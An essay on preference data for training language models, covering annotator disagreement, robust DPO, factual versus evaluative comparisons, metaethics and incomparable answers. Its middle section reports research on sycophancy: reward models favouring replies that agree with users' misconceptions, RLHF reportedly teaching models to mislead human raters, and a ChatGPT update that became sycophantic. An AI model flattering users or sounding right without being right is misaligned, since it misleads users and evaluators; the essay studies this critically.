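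One of their examples shows why. For 90% of users, answer Y scores 0.5 more than answer X. The other 10% find Y offensive and score it 10.5 less than X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56% of labels favour Y, although X has the higher average score by 0.6. A population in which everyone scores Y about 0.24 more than X would also produce 56% of labels for Y, but there Y has the higher average. A developer looking for the answer with the higher average therefore can't identify it from these labels alone.

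Knowing which labels come from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person will judge two different comparisons, then apply it to two identical comparisons, which in effect simulates asking someone twice. They use the result to estimate how much users differ and to correct DPO. The correction is approximate and depends on the model generalising well from different comparisons to identical ones.

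If every type of user judges every comparison, the average score gap between two responses, X and Y, can be recovered exactly. The ratio between the chance that all types choose Y and the chance that all choose X depends only on the sum of their score gaps, so the average can be calculated from unanimous verdicts. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that recovers the best model must discard every case in which the types disagree. If some types nearly always chose A on assisted dying and others nearly always chose B, almost no data on that question would remain. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which takes more resources.

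Average scores are also a questionable measure of how much people care. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap between two answers' scores means that a person chooses the same one very consistently. Someone who mildly but predictably prefers B therefore gets a larger gap than someone who cares deeply about the issue but is torn. Even if we knew everyone's scores exactly, we would still have to decide how much weight each person's preference deserves. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine preferences a social and policy question.

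### Choosing among three answers

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes showing each annotator three answers and asking for the best. It calls these "ternary preferences", but *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for comparisons of two answers that allow a tie.

If each person answers only once, pairwise comparisons can't distinguish exactly opposed tastes from indifference. Suppose half of a population gives scores of 2, 0 and −2 to three answers on assisted dying, one strongly for autonomy, one moderate and one strongly for protection. The other half gives the reverse scores. Every pair of answers then splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people choose among all three, and the Bradley–Terry formula extends to three options in the usual way, the two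 strong answers get 44% each and the moderate one gets 12%. Indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time, so the moderate answer's low share shows that the population is divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that asking each person to choose once among three answers can reveal the whole distribution of tastes in an infinitely large population. This requires that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, that the answers vary enough, and that people's weights are unrelated to which answers they see. Asking each person to compare many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which is large for any realistic reward model.

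The inference from three-way choices relies more on assumptions about individuals than the inference from repeated questions does. If everyone were alike and found the moderate answer dull beside two bolder ones, the result could also be 44%, 12% and 44%. The formula excludes this possibility because it treats a person's ranking of two answers as independent of the other options shown.

The practical gains so far are modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Models trained on three-way choices predicted the preferences of the two opposed groups 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. Models trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached 76% and 77%.

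### Stable answers can still be wrong

The calculation from repeated questions assumes that, apart from a person's stable lean, their second answer doesn't depend on their first, but people may remember what they chose. If half of the wavering population repeated their first answer, self-disagreement would fall from 42% to 21%, and the formula would give a persistent disagreement of 0.42 when the true value is zero. A longer gap between the two questions reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds, and the formula would count those real changes of view as noise.

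Annotators' habits can also be mistaken for convictions. If the 60% without a preference always chose the longer answer, they would give the same answer every time and appear committed to it. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from different values, interpretations of the task, or standards for judging answers. Two annotators who read the same instructions differently could each answer consistently and still disagree.

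Consistency also doesn't show that an annotator is right. Suppose 30% of annotators believe that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa and choose the answer naming him every time. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 42% of the time and nobody would contradict themselves, just as in the divided population. Inconsistency isn't always a mistake, either. Someone torn between autonomy and protection might choose A on Monday and B on Thursday and mean it both times, yet their answers would look like those of someone who prefers A and sometimes misclicks.

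Repeated questions can therefore show that Daniel's vote for B was no accident, but they would show the same about a vote for Zuma. The vote for Zuma is a mistake because someone else holds the office, which a developer can look up. To call Daniel's vote a mistake, the developer would need to know whether any comparable fact settles the question of assisted dying.

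## Which comparisons are factual, which are evaluative, and which are both?

A factual comparison has a correct label because something other than the annotators' opinions settles it, such as a record, measurement or calculation. If a hundred annotators all chose an answer naming Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa, all hundred labels would be wrong.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues built a set of such comparisons for *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They had a language model write two similar answers to each of 100 questions, then put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer while trying to keep its style the same. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the correct number of storeys, eight, and the other gives nine. Three people compared every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons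 a tie, and in the rest they chose the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time. One AI judge improved from 63% to 81% when it could search the web to check claims.

A dataset's official labels can be wrong too. Findeis and colleagues checked the published solutions to 116 maths problems and found mistakes in two, so in those two comparisons the answer labelled wrong was right.

Even in a factual comparison, "better" means "more accurate" only if accuracy should decide the comparison. Someone who noticed the ninth storey and still preferred that answer for its prose would not be mistaken about the tower. On most factual questions, nearly everyone wants accuracy to decide, so this value judgment goes unnoticed. It matters more when a prompt asks for something dangerous. On some prompts that a model should refuse, the fact-checking judge chose the more accurate answer over the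 refusal, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

### Evidence that people prefer wrong answers

Annotators miss factual errors partly because a confident style misleads them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, and they thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness, but this could partly be because good answers sound more assured.

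Lay people have particular trouble with specialised subjects. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 300 participants in which AI answers that physicians considered inaccurate received about the same ratings for validity and trustworthiness as answers written by doctors.

People may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply explained the mistake and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Claude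 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgments, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above a full explanation 45% of the time. The 45% figure is more worrying, since a bare contradiction is a poor answer even when it is true. But this was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

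The effect is smaller in existing preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at prompts in which users made a claim. In a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this agreement was appropriate. Annotators were right to prefer an answer that agreed when the user had made a valid factual claim, and in those cases the gap was over 14 points in each of the first two datasets.

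A preference for agreement is also hard to call a mistake when the topic has no settled answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of a chatbot. People rated the version that put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable version 4.47. In a separate test with a user who kept pressing false claims, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time and the agreeable one 9%. But the participants never saw that test, and Naveed and Fain point out that they may have disliked the chatbot's tone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood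 them best, and choosing a chatbot in order to feel understood is not a factual error.

Citations offer a more direct check, because researchers can look up whether a source supports a claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that irrelevant citations were linked to users' preferences nearly as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This is a correlation from about 800 conversations. On questions about scientific literature, by contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people penalised citations that did not match the reference list. Labels probably reflect the facts better when annotators know the subject and can check the claims.

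Training on approval could make these problems worse, since a model might learn to sound right without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that after such training, people accepted 70% of the model's wrong reading-comprehension answers, up from 47%. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that in over 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people, but the original result is now poor evidence about ordinary training. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* offers some evidence from a deployed system.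 It says that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward may have contributed to the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

### Words and standards that mix facts with values

The misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected differ in kind. One is that the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) converges, which mathematicians can disprove. Another is that "all debt is bad and harmful". Nearly everyone would reject that, but partly because they value what people do with loans. A third is that "evidence strongly suggests" moderate wine drinking is healthy. Whether that is false depends on how much evidence counts as strong.

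Some words both describe and evaluate. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Whether they apply depends on what happened, and applying them usually gives someone a reason to act or to refrain. Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, while a historian who calls a king exceptionally cruel may simply be describing his reign. If one answer calls the king cruel and another calls him strict, annotators can check the record of executions, but they must still judge which word fits.

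Philosophers who keep facts and values apart, such as R. M. Hare, reply that we can divide a word like "cruel" into a description, perhaps "knowingly causes suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. John McDowell doubted that anyone could complete the description. Dentists and marathon coaches knowingly cause suffering, and if we exclude them by writing "needless suffering", we have to judge which suffering is needed. Someone who did not see why people object to cruelty would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

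One good reply to this is that an outsider can learn to apply a word without sharing the attitude, as an atheist can learn what a religious community calls blasphemous. Another is that a writer can avoid the word, for example by writing "The king had 3,000 people executed without trial" and letting readers decide whether to condemn it. Putnam himself accepted that it is often useful to distinguish facts from values, but he objected to the idea that every claim must be entirely factual or entirely evaluative.

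Values also affect how much evidence people demand. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If wrongly accepting a claim does harm F and wrongly rejecting it does harm M, accepting it does less expected harm when its probability is above

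F / (F + M).

Suppose two annotators both think there is an 80% chance that legal safeguards protect vulnerable patients. One thinks wrongly trusting the safeguards is as bad as wrongly distrusting them, and so needs a probability above 50% to say that they work. The other thinks wrongly trusting them is nine times as bad, and so needs more than 90%. The first would therefore prefer an answer saying that the safeguards work and the second would not, even though they agree about the evidence.

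Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let others decide what to do. Likewise, an answer that gave the 80% figure might satisfy both annotators. Heather Douglas argued that value judgments enter before anyone can state a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study and disagreed about how many showed tumours. To classify a borderline slide, a researcher has to consider whether it would be worse to miss a tumour or to report a false one. But Douglas held that values may affect only how much evidence we require, and that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. On her view there can still be a correct label, because whether a rat has a tumour does not depend on the pathologist's threshold.

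An answer can also express values through its choice of true statements. Fact-checking the two assisted-dying answers would not show which is better, because they differ in emphasis, not accuracy. The sociologist Max Weber held that values guide which questions researchers ask, but that sound findings hold for people with other values too. Similarly, values can guide which claims an answer includes, but the truth of each factual claim does not depend on those values. The comparison between two answers may therefore be evaluative even when most of their claims are factual. Most comparisons of long answers are probably both factual and evaluative.

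A model's behaviour is a poor guide to which topics are factual. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) sorts topics into hard facts, soft facts and opinions, and reports how often a model agreed with users on each side. On climate change, the model agreed with one side 95% of the time and the other 6%. Its agreement was similarly one-sided on vegetarianism, which the paper classes as opinion, at 85% and 0%.

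### Disagreements about style and unclear requests

Many disagreements between annotators have little to do with facts or morals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of answers, mostly to real users' requests. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset, listed ten causes, and had three people classify 50 more from each.

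| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
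| Errors | Mistakes or defects in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75% of disagreements. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server and the other displayed its command line, and each followed a reasonable reading of the request.

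The errors in the last row are mistakes in the answers. Annotators disagreed because some missed a mistake or thought it less serious, so 14% and 24% are not estimates of the flip rate. Values play a larger part in the rows on refusals, where one prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Disagreements over refusals were common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, so the shares depend heavily on the prompts. They would be different in a dataset full of questions like the one on assisted dying. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from reading the answers, and an annotator who chose the shorter answer may have had another reason. The three people who classified the causes agreed only moderately.

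These results complicate the usual division of disagreement into noise and signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement from inattention and unclear guidelines as noise that hides the true label, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal. A preference for short answers is neither a mistake nor much of a moral conviction, and developers can often deal with it by letting users choose the length.

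### Splitting the assisted-dying comparison

The assisted-dying comparison involves unclear instructions, factual uncertainty and a conflict of values, and a developer could try to separate them. With Ruth's misclick corrected, 69 annotators prefer A and 31 prefer B. The prompt is about whether assisted dying should be legal but doesn't specify for whom. Some annotators may picture patients with weeks to live, and others anyone with a chronic illness. They may also be judging how well an answer is argued or whether its conclusion is right. Suppose the developer specifies terminally ill adults and asks which conclusion is better. Nine annotators who had been thinking of chronic illness switch from B to A, and four who had chosen A because they thought it was better written switch to B, which makes the split 74 to 26.

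Evidence might settle another part of the disagreement, since researchers could measure the pressure described in answer B. They could study how many applicants say relatives urged them to apply, and whether poor or disabled people apply more often than others. Suppose good studies find that pressure is rare, and eight supporters of B had chosen it only because they expected pressure to be common. If those eight switch to A, the split becomes 82 to 18. If the studies instead found that pressure was common, some supporters of A might switch to B.

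Daniel is one of the remaining 18. He accepts the studies but thinks the law should not risk even a few wrongful deaths to give other people a choice. The other 82 accept the same studies and disagree. In this invented example, 13 people changed their answer because the question became clearer, and eight because they learned something. Only Ruth's label was flipped in the way robust DPO assumes.

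Supporters of either answer could object to how the developer made these splits. Asking only about terminally ill adults helped A, and asking about anyone with a chronic illness would have helped B. The studies also need a definition of pressure. A study that counts only threats would leave out a father whose daughter mentions every week what his care costs, while one that counts everyone who feels like a burden would include him. "Pressure" is like "cruel", because deciding whether it applies partly means deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. If the evidence is limited, someone also has to decide whether supporters of the law must show that it is safe or opponents must show that it is dangerous.

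Unclear wording and differences in values can also be hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of disagreement between annotators and notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. Annotators who worry about disabled people may be the most likely to read the prompt as covering chronic illness.

Calling the remaining disagreement one of values is controversial. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader with a separate category for religious and value-based claims because they considered empirical checks inappropriate for them. Someone who believes that God forbids assisted dying may accept that no experiment could show this and still think it true. The grader also classed over a hundred claims about moral or interpersonal matters in Chatbot Arena as invalid. Such claims often include factual ones, such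 as what a friend did, but grading them still required determining where the factual part ended.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions. A study can report both how many patients faced threats and how many felt like a burden, and people on each side can accept both figures. A developer can ask about terminal and chronic illness separately and have supporters of both answers agree on the definitions before anyone collects data. Daniel and his opponents could then agree on every figure and still think each other wrong. Whether either side would be right depends on whether moral questions have true answers.

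## Do moral and political questions have true answers?

Nadia is one of the 82 annotators who accept the same studies as Daniel but prefer answer A. Whether their comparison has a correct label, beyond what each of them meant to click or what most people prefer, depends on what moral claims are. That question belongs to metaethics, and philosophers have given at least five kinds of answer to it.

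### What could make one answer true

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, B could be the better answer even if all hundred annotators chose A. Realists disagree about how anyone could discover moral truths. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that goodness is a natural property, which people learn about through experience and theory, much as scientists learn about the world. Others think that moral facts are not part of nature and that we can only reflect on cases and principles and try to make our judgments fit together. Neither approach lets a developer determine the correct label just by counting a hundred votes.

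Realists need not think that every moral question has an answer. Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realism is the claim only that some moral truths are objective. A realist could believe that slavery is objectively wrong but that nothing settles the question of assisted dying.

Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a culture's or a person's. Gilbert Harman compared this to motion: a passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track but not relative to the seat. On this view, each standard has its own correct label. A may be correct by Nadia's standard and B by Daniel's, depending on what each standard implies given the facts. People can get this wrong, since Daniel might misjudge what his own principles require. But a robust method is meant to find one label per comparison, and under relativism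 there is a single correct label only if all the annotators share a standard.

In the simplest version of relativism, "assisted dying is wrong" means "I disapprove of assisted dying". G. E. Moore objected to this view in 1912. If it were true, Daniel and Nadia would each be reporting their own attitude and would not be disagreeing. Some relativists reply that two people can disagree by wanting incompatible things, even if everything they say is true.

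Constructivists think the correct answer is whatever a suitable procedure or point of view would produce. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The correct label would then depend on whether people at risk of pressure could reasonably reject a permissive law, and whether dying patients could reasonably reject a ban. These questions are easier to discuss than whether a moral fact exists, but Daniel and Nadia would probably also disagree about what is reasonable. Sharon Street's version starts from whatever a person already values, so it could give the two of them different labels.

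Under constructivism, a political question can also have a different answer from the moral question behind it. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that laws on fundamental matters should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and he called such principles reasonable rather than true. Daniel could therefore think assisted dying is morally wrong and still conclude that the law should permit it. The prompt is about the law, so an annotator who answers from personal conscience may be answering the moral question instead.

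Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval, rather than describe facts. In 1936 A. J. Ayer concluded that such judgments are neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn later argued that expressivists can still use the word "true", because "It is true that the law should permit assisted dying" adds nothing to "The law should permit assisted dying". Anyone who sincerely says the second can also say the first. She can also say that she might be mistaken, meaning that she might change her mind if her outlook improved.

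An expressivist can therefore call A the correct label, but doing so means taking Nadia's side. A developer who marks Daniel's vote as an error also takes a side, and the only way to find the correct label is to think about assisted dying itself.

R. M. Hare argued for this kind of view in 1952. If two communities applied "good" to very different things but both used it to commend, we would still say that they disagree about what is good, which suggests that the word's function is to commend. A defender of Boyd's theory can reply that people can refer to the same property and be badly wrong about it, just as they talked about water long before they knew what it was made of. Peter Geach raised a different problem for expressivists. Someone can accept "If assisted dying is wrong, helping a person travel abroad for it is wrong" without disapproving of either, so "wrong" must contribute something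 other than disapproval. Expressivists have offered several solutions, but none is generally accepted.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, but they think there are no such facts. On this view, "The law ought to permit assisted dying" and "The law ought to forbid it" are both false, just as two people who blame different witches for a spell are both mistaken. If error theorists are right, the comparison has no morally correct label.

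### The argument from disagreement

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued from the variety of moral opinion roughly as follows.

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within a society.
2. This alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate and their hypotheses are speculative.
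3. Moral disagreement seems to come from different ways of life. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. This explains the variety better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values and most people perceive them badly.
5. We therefore have less reason to believe in objective values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) identifies a weakness in the last step. People could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and monogamy could still be right. Mackie's explanation doesn't require moral facts, but it doesn't rule them out. A more direct argument needs a further premise, such as David Wiggins's suggestion that people in favourable conditions will tend to agree on what is true. Given that premise, if careful and well-informed people kept disagreeing about assisted dying, we could conclude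 that the question has no true answer.

Realists reply that we rarely see people in such conditions. People often disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Similarly, eight supporters of B changed their minds when they saw the studies on pressure. Other disagreements are only apparent, such as the one with the nine annotators who had been thinking of chronic illness. Self-interest, prejudice and lack of reflection may explain many of the rest. Derek Parfit added that people have practised non-religious ethics for a fairly short time, so they may still come to agree.

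Some philosophers have looked for a real disagreement that would survive all this. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich cited research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why white southerners in the United States are more accepting than northerners of violence in response to an insult. Cohen and Nisbett traced the difference to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation deterred thieves. Neither side seems to be missing a fact. But Doris and his colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and the difference might disappear if both sides thought systematically about their views. Daniel's disagreement might disappear in the same way, since the fact that he accepts the studies shows only that ignorance of them does not explain his vote.

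Realists also object that the argument proves too much. Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will and whether numbers exist, but few conclude that these questions have no answers. They also disagree about whether there are moral truths, so if lasting disagreement ruled out a true answer, Mackie's own theory could not be true. Mackie's defenders can reply that his argument depends on why people disagree, not on the fact that they do. He thinks people's ways of life explain their moral opinions, and it is hard to see how a way of life could explain someone's opinion about numbers.

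## Can it be that neither answer is better?

Even if moral realism is true, one of two answers need not be better than the other. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My father died of bowel cancer in May. Would he have lived if I had made him see a doctor at Christmas?" A frank answer explains that earlier diagnosis improves survival on average, so he might have had a better chance, though nobody can know. A gentle answer explains that such symptoms often have harmless causes, that the user could not have known, and that many bereaved people feel guilty. Both are accurate. Nadia reads them carefully and concludes that neither is better.

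If she meant that the answers are equally good, the correct label would be a tie, but a simple test suggests that she means something else.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the developer fixes one clumsy sentence in the frank answer. Nadia thinks the polished version is better than the original, but she still doesn't think it is better than the gentle answer. A smoother sentence can hardly settle whether a grieving person needs candour or comfort. Her judgments lead to a surprising conclusion:

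1. The frank answer is neither better nor worse than the gentle answer.
2. The polished frank answer is better than the frank answer.
3. The polished frank answer is not better than the gentle answer.
4. If the frank and gentle answers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The polished answer would then be better than the gentle one, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
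5. The frank answer is therefore not better than the gentle answer, not worse, and not equally good.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument and traces it to Ronald de Sousa, who gave a version in 1974. His version is about what people prefer, so the argument doesn't depend on moral realism. It requires the same standard for every comparison, which here is how good each text is as a reply to this person. If the developer had asked which answer says more about survival, the choice would clearly have been the frank one.

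The argument also needs more than the lack of a common unit for candour and comfort. In a later paper, *Hard Choices*, Chang points out that people can rank things without such a unit. A lifetime achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both.

### Could one answer be better without anyone knowing?

Perhaps Nadia is wrong, and one answer is better although she can't tell which. For example, if the frank answer is slightly worse than the gentle one, the polished version might still be worse. The two answers do different kinds of good, so she could easily misjudge a small difference.

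Chang objects that in some cases there is nothing to be ignorant of. You might taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. You are the authority on how they taste to you. A defender of the ignorance view can accept this about drinks but point out that Nadia has no such authority over what is best for a bereaved stranger. So Chang adds the case of a hiring committee that studies everything two philosophers have written, seeks opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The defender can reply that people who search hard for a ranking and fail may wrongly conclude that none exists. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, and that the defender must explain why careful people would make this mistake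 so often.

Another version of the argument doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It uses a long series of frank answers, each a tiny improvement on the last, running from one clearly worse than the gentle answer to one clearly better. If no tiny improvement can turn a worse answer into a better one, some answer in the series must be neither better nor worse than the gentle one. That answer can't be equally good either, because then half a tiny improvement would make it better and half a step back would make it worse, so one tiny improvement would be enough to turn a worse answer into a better one. To resist this conclusion, someone who thinks we just don't know which answer is better has to accept that a tiny improvement does this somewhere in the series.

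A case for a complete ranking can also be made from language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that "better" obeys the same logic as every other comparative, and that this logic includes a principle they call Comparability: if two things can be assessed for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. The inference "This reply is very good and that one isn't, so this one is better" seems plainly valid. Anything at least as good as a very good reply is also very good, so the premises imply that the other reply is not at least as good as this one. But to conclude that this one is better, we also need it to be at least as good as the other, which follows from Comparability.

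If Dorr and colleagues are right, step 5 can't be true. But the ranking need not be a hidden fact, because "better" might be too vague to settle which answer ranks higher.

### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that "better" has borderline cases, much as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. On the account of vagueness he uses, a vague word has multiple precise meanings, called sharpenings. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

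Suppose the frank answer deserves 8 for candour and 4 for comfort, and the gentle answer deserves 4 and 8. Suppose also that the meaning of "better reply" allows candour any weight from 40% to 60%, with the rest going to comfort. The frank answer wins if candour's weight is above 50% and the gentle answer wins if it is below, so neither is definitely better. If the polished version of the frank answer deserves 8.2 and 4.2, it beats the original at every weight, but it beats the gentle answer only when candour's weight is above 47.5%. Nadia's judgments then make sense if she means that neither answer is *definitely* better. A frank answer that deserved 9 and 5 would beat the gentle answer at every permitted weight.

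Broome used to argue that vagueness leaves no room for any other explanation. His argument relied on the "collapsing principle" that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives the counterexample of a traveller who prefers large countries to others and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. But by the same reasoning applied to France and China, France is definitely not large. Elson concludes that the principle is "either false or empty", and Broome now accepts that it isn't true in every case.

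Broome's newer argument is about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, but it applies equally well to chatbots. On Monday the developer chooses the gentle answer over the polished frank one. On Tuesday, when the polished version is no longer available, the developer replaces the gentle answer with the original frank one. The developer has ended up with the frank answer after turning down a better version of it. If neither option was better on either day, it is hard to say where the developer went wrong. On the vagueness view, one of the choices was definitely a mistake, because at any weight for candour where the polished answer is not better than the gentle one, the gentle one must be better than the original. At a weight of 55% the mistake was on Monday, and at 45% it was on Tuesday.

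Chang's main objection is that we can settle borderline cases arbitrarily. If two people have to sort a borderline man into "bald" or "not bald", they may as well toss a coin, and if they sort him differently they have nothing to argue about. But a coin toss would be a strange way to decide whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people happy. A defender of vagueness could answer that we toss coins over baldness because nothing depends on it, whereas something usually depends on which option is better. Chang agrees that people would have reason to argue if their taxes depended on who was bald, but thinks they can argue about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo even when nothing is at stake.

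### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz accepted the conclusion of the small-improvement argument. His example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is someone who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would still not be better for this person than the musical one. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. On this view, Nadia could know everything about the two replies and still be right that neither is better and that they aren't equal.

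The usual objection is that people choose careers for good reasons, which seems impossible if the options are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz replied that if there are good reasons for both options, those reasons justify choosing either. On this view, the chatbot could send either reply. Chang doubts this, because two options can each be "not worse" than the other merely because comparing them has failed.

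Chang instead proposes that the two are comparable in a fourth way, called parity. The argument can start with a terrible frank answer that gets the illness wrong and insults the user. It is clearly worse than the gentle answer, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements, each in one respect, then turns it into the frank answer Nadia read. Chang's premise is that a tiny change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before, so the frank answer must still be comparable with the gentle one. If it is also not better, worse or equally good, some other relation must hold between them. (Chang's own series runs from Michelangelo down to an imaginary, very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, and compares each with Mozart.) *Hard Choices* describes this relation as a difference that is not zero but favours neither side. Lengths can't differ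 in that way, but Chang sees no reason to assume that values behave like lengths, because values have qualities as well as quantities.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient one that removing one grain never stops something from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang replies that "comparable", unlike "heap", doesn't seem to come in degrees, though Chang isn't sure that this settles the matter.

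The premise about tiny changes also has exceptions. Suppose one answer counts as better only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. An answer that scores 8 for candour and 7 for comfort is then incomparable with one that scores 7 for candour and 8 for comfort. One more point for comfort would make the first answer better. Chang therefore limits the premise to cases in which we can balance one value against another. A supporter of Raz could deny that we can always do this with candour and comfort.

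### What would the correct label be?

Each explanation has different consequences for a label that means "this answer is better".

| How the answers compare | "The frank answer is better" | "The gentle answer is better" | Accurate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | False | False | Tie |
| Incomparable | False | False | Cannot be compared |
| On a par | False | False | On a par |
| Vague which is better | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | No definite winner |
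| One is better, but nobody knows which | True or false, but unknown | True or false, but unknown | One of the two forced labels |

Vagueness can also affect only one of the two claims. If candour's weight could be anything from 50% to 60%, "the gentle answer is better" would be false at every weight in that range, while "the frank answer is better" would be true at every weight except exactly 50%.

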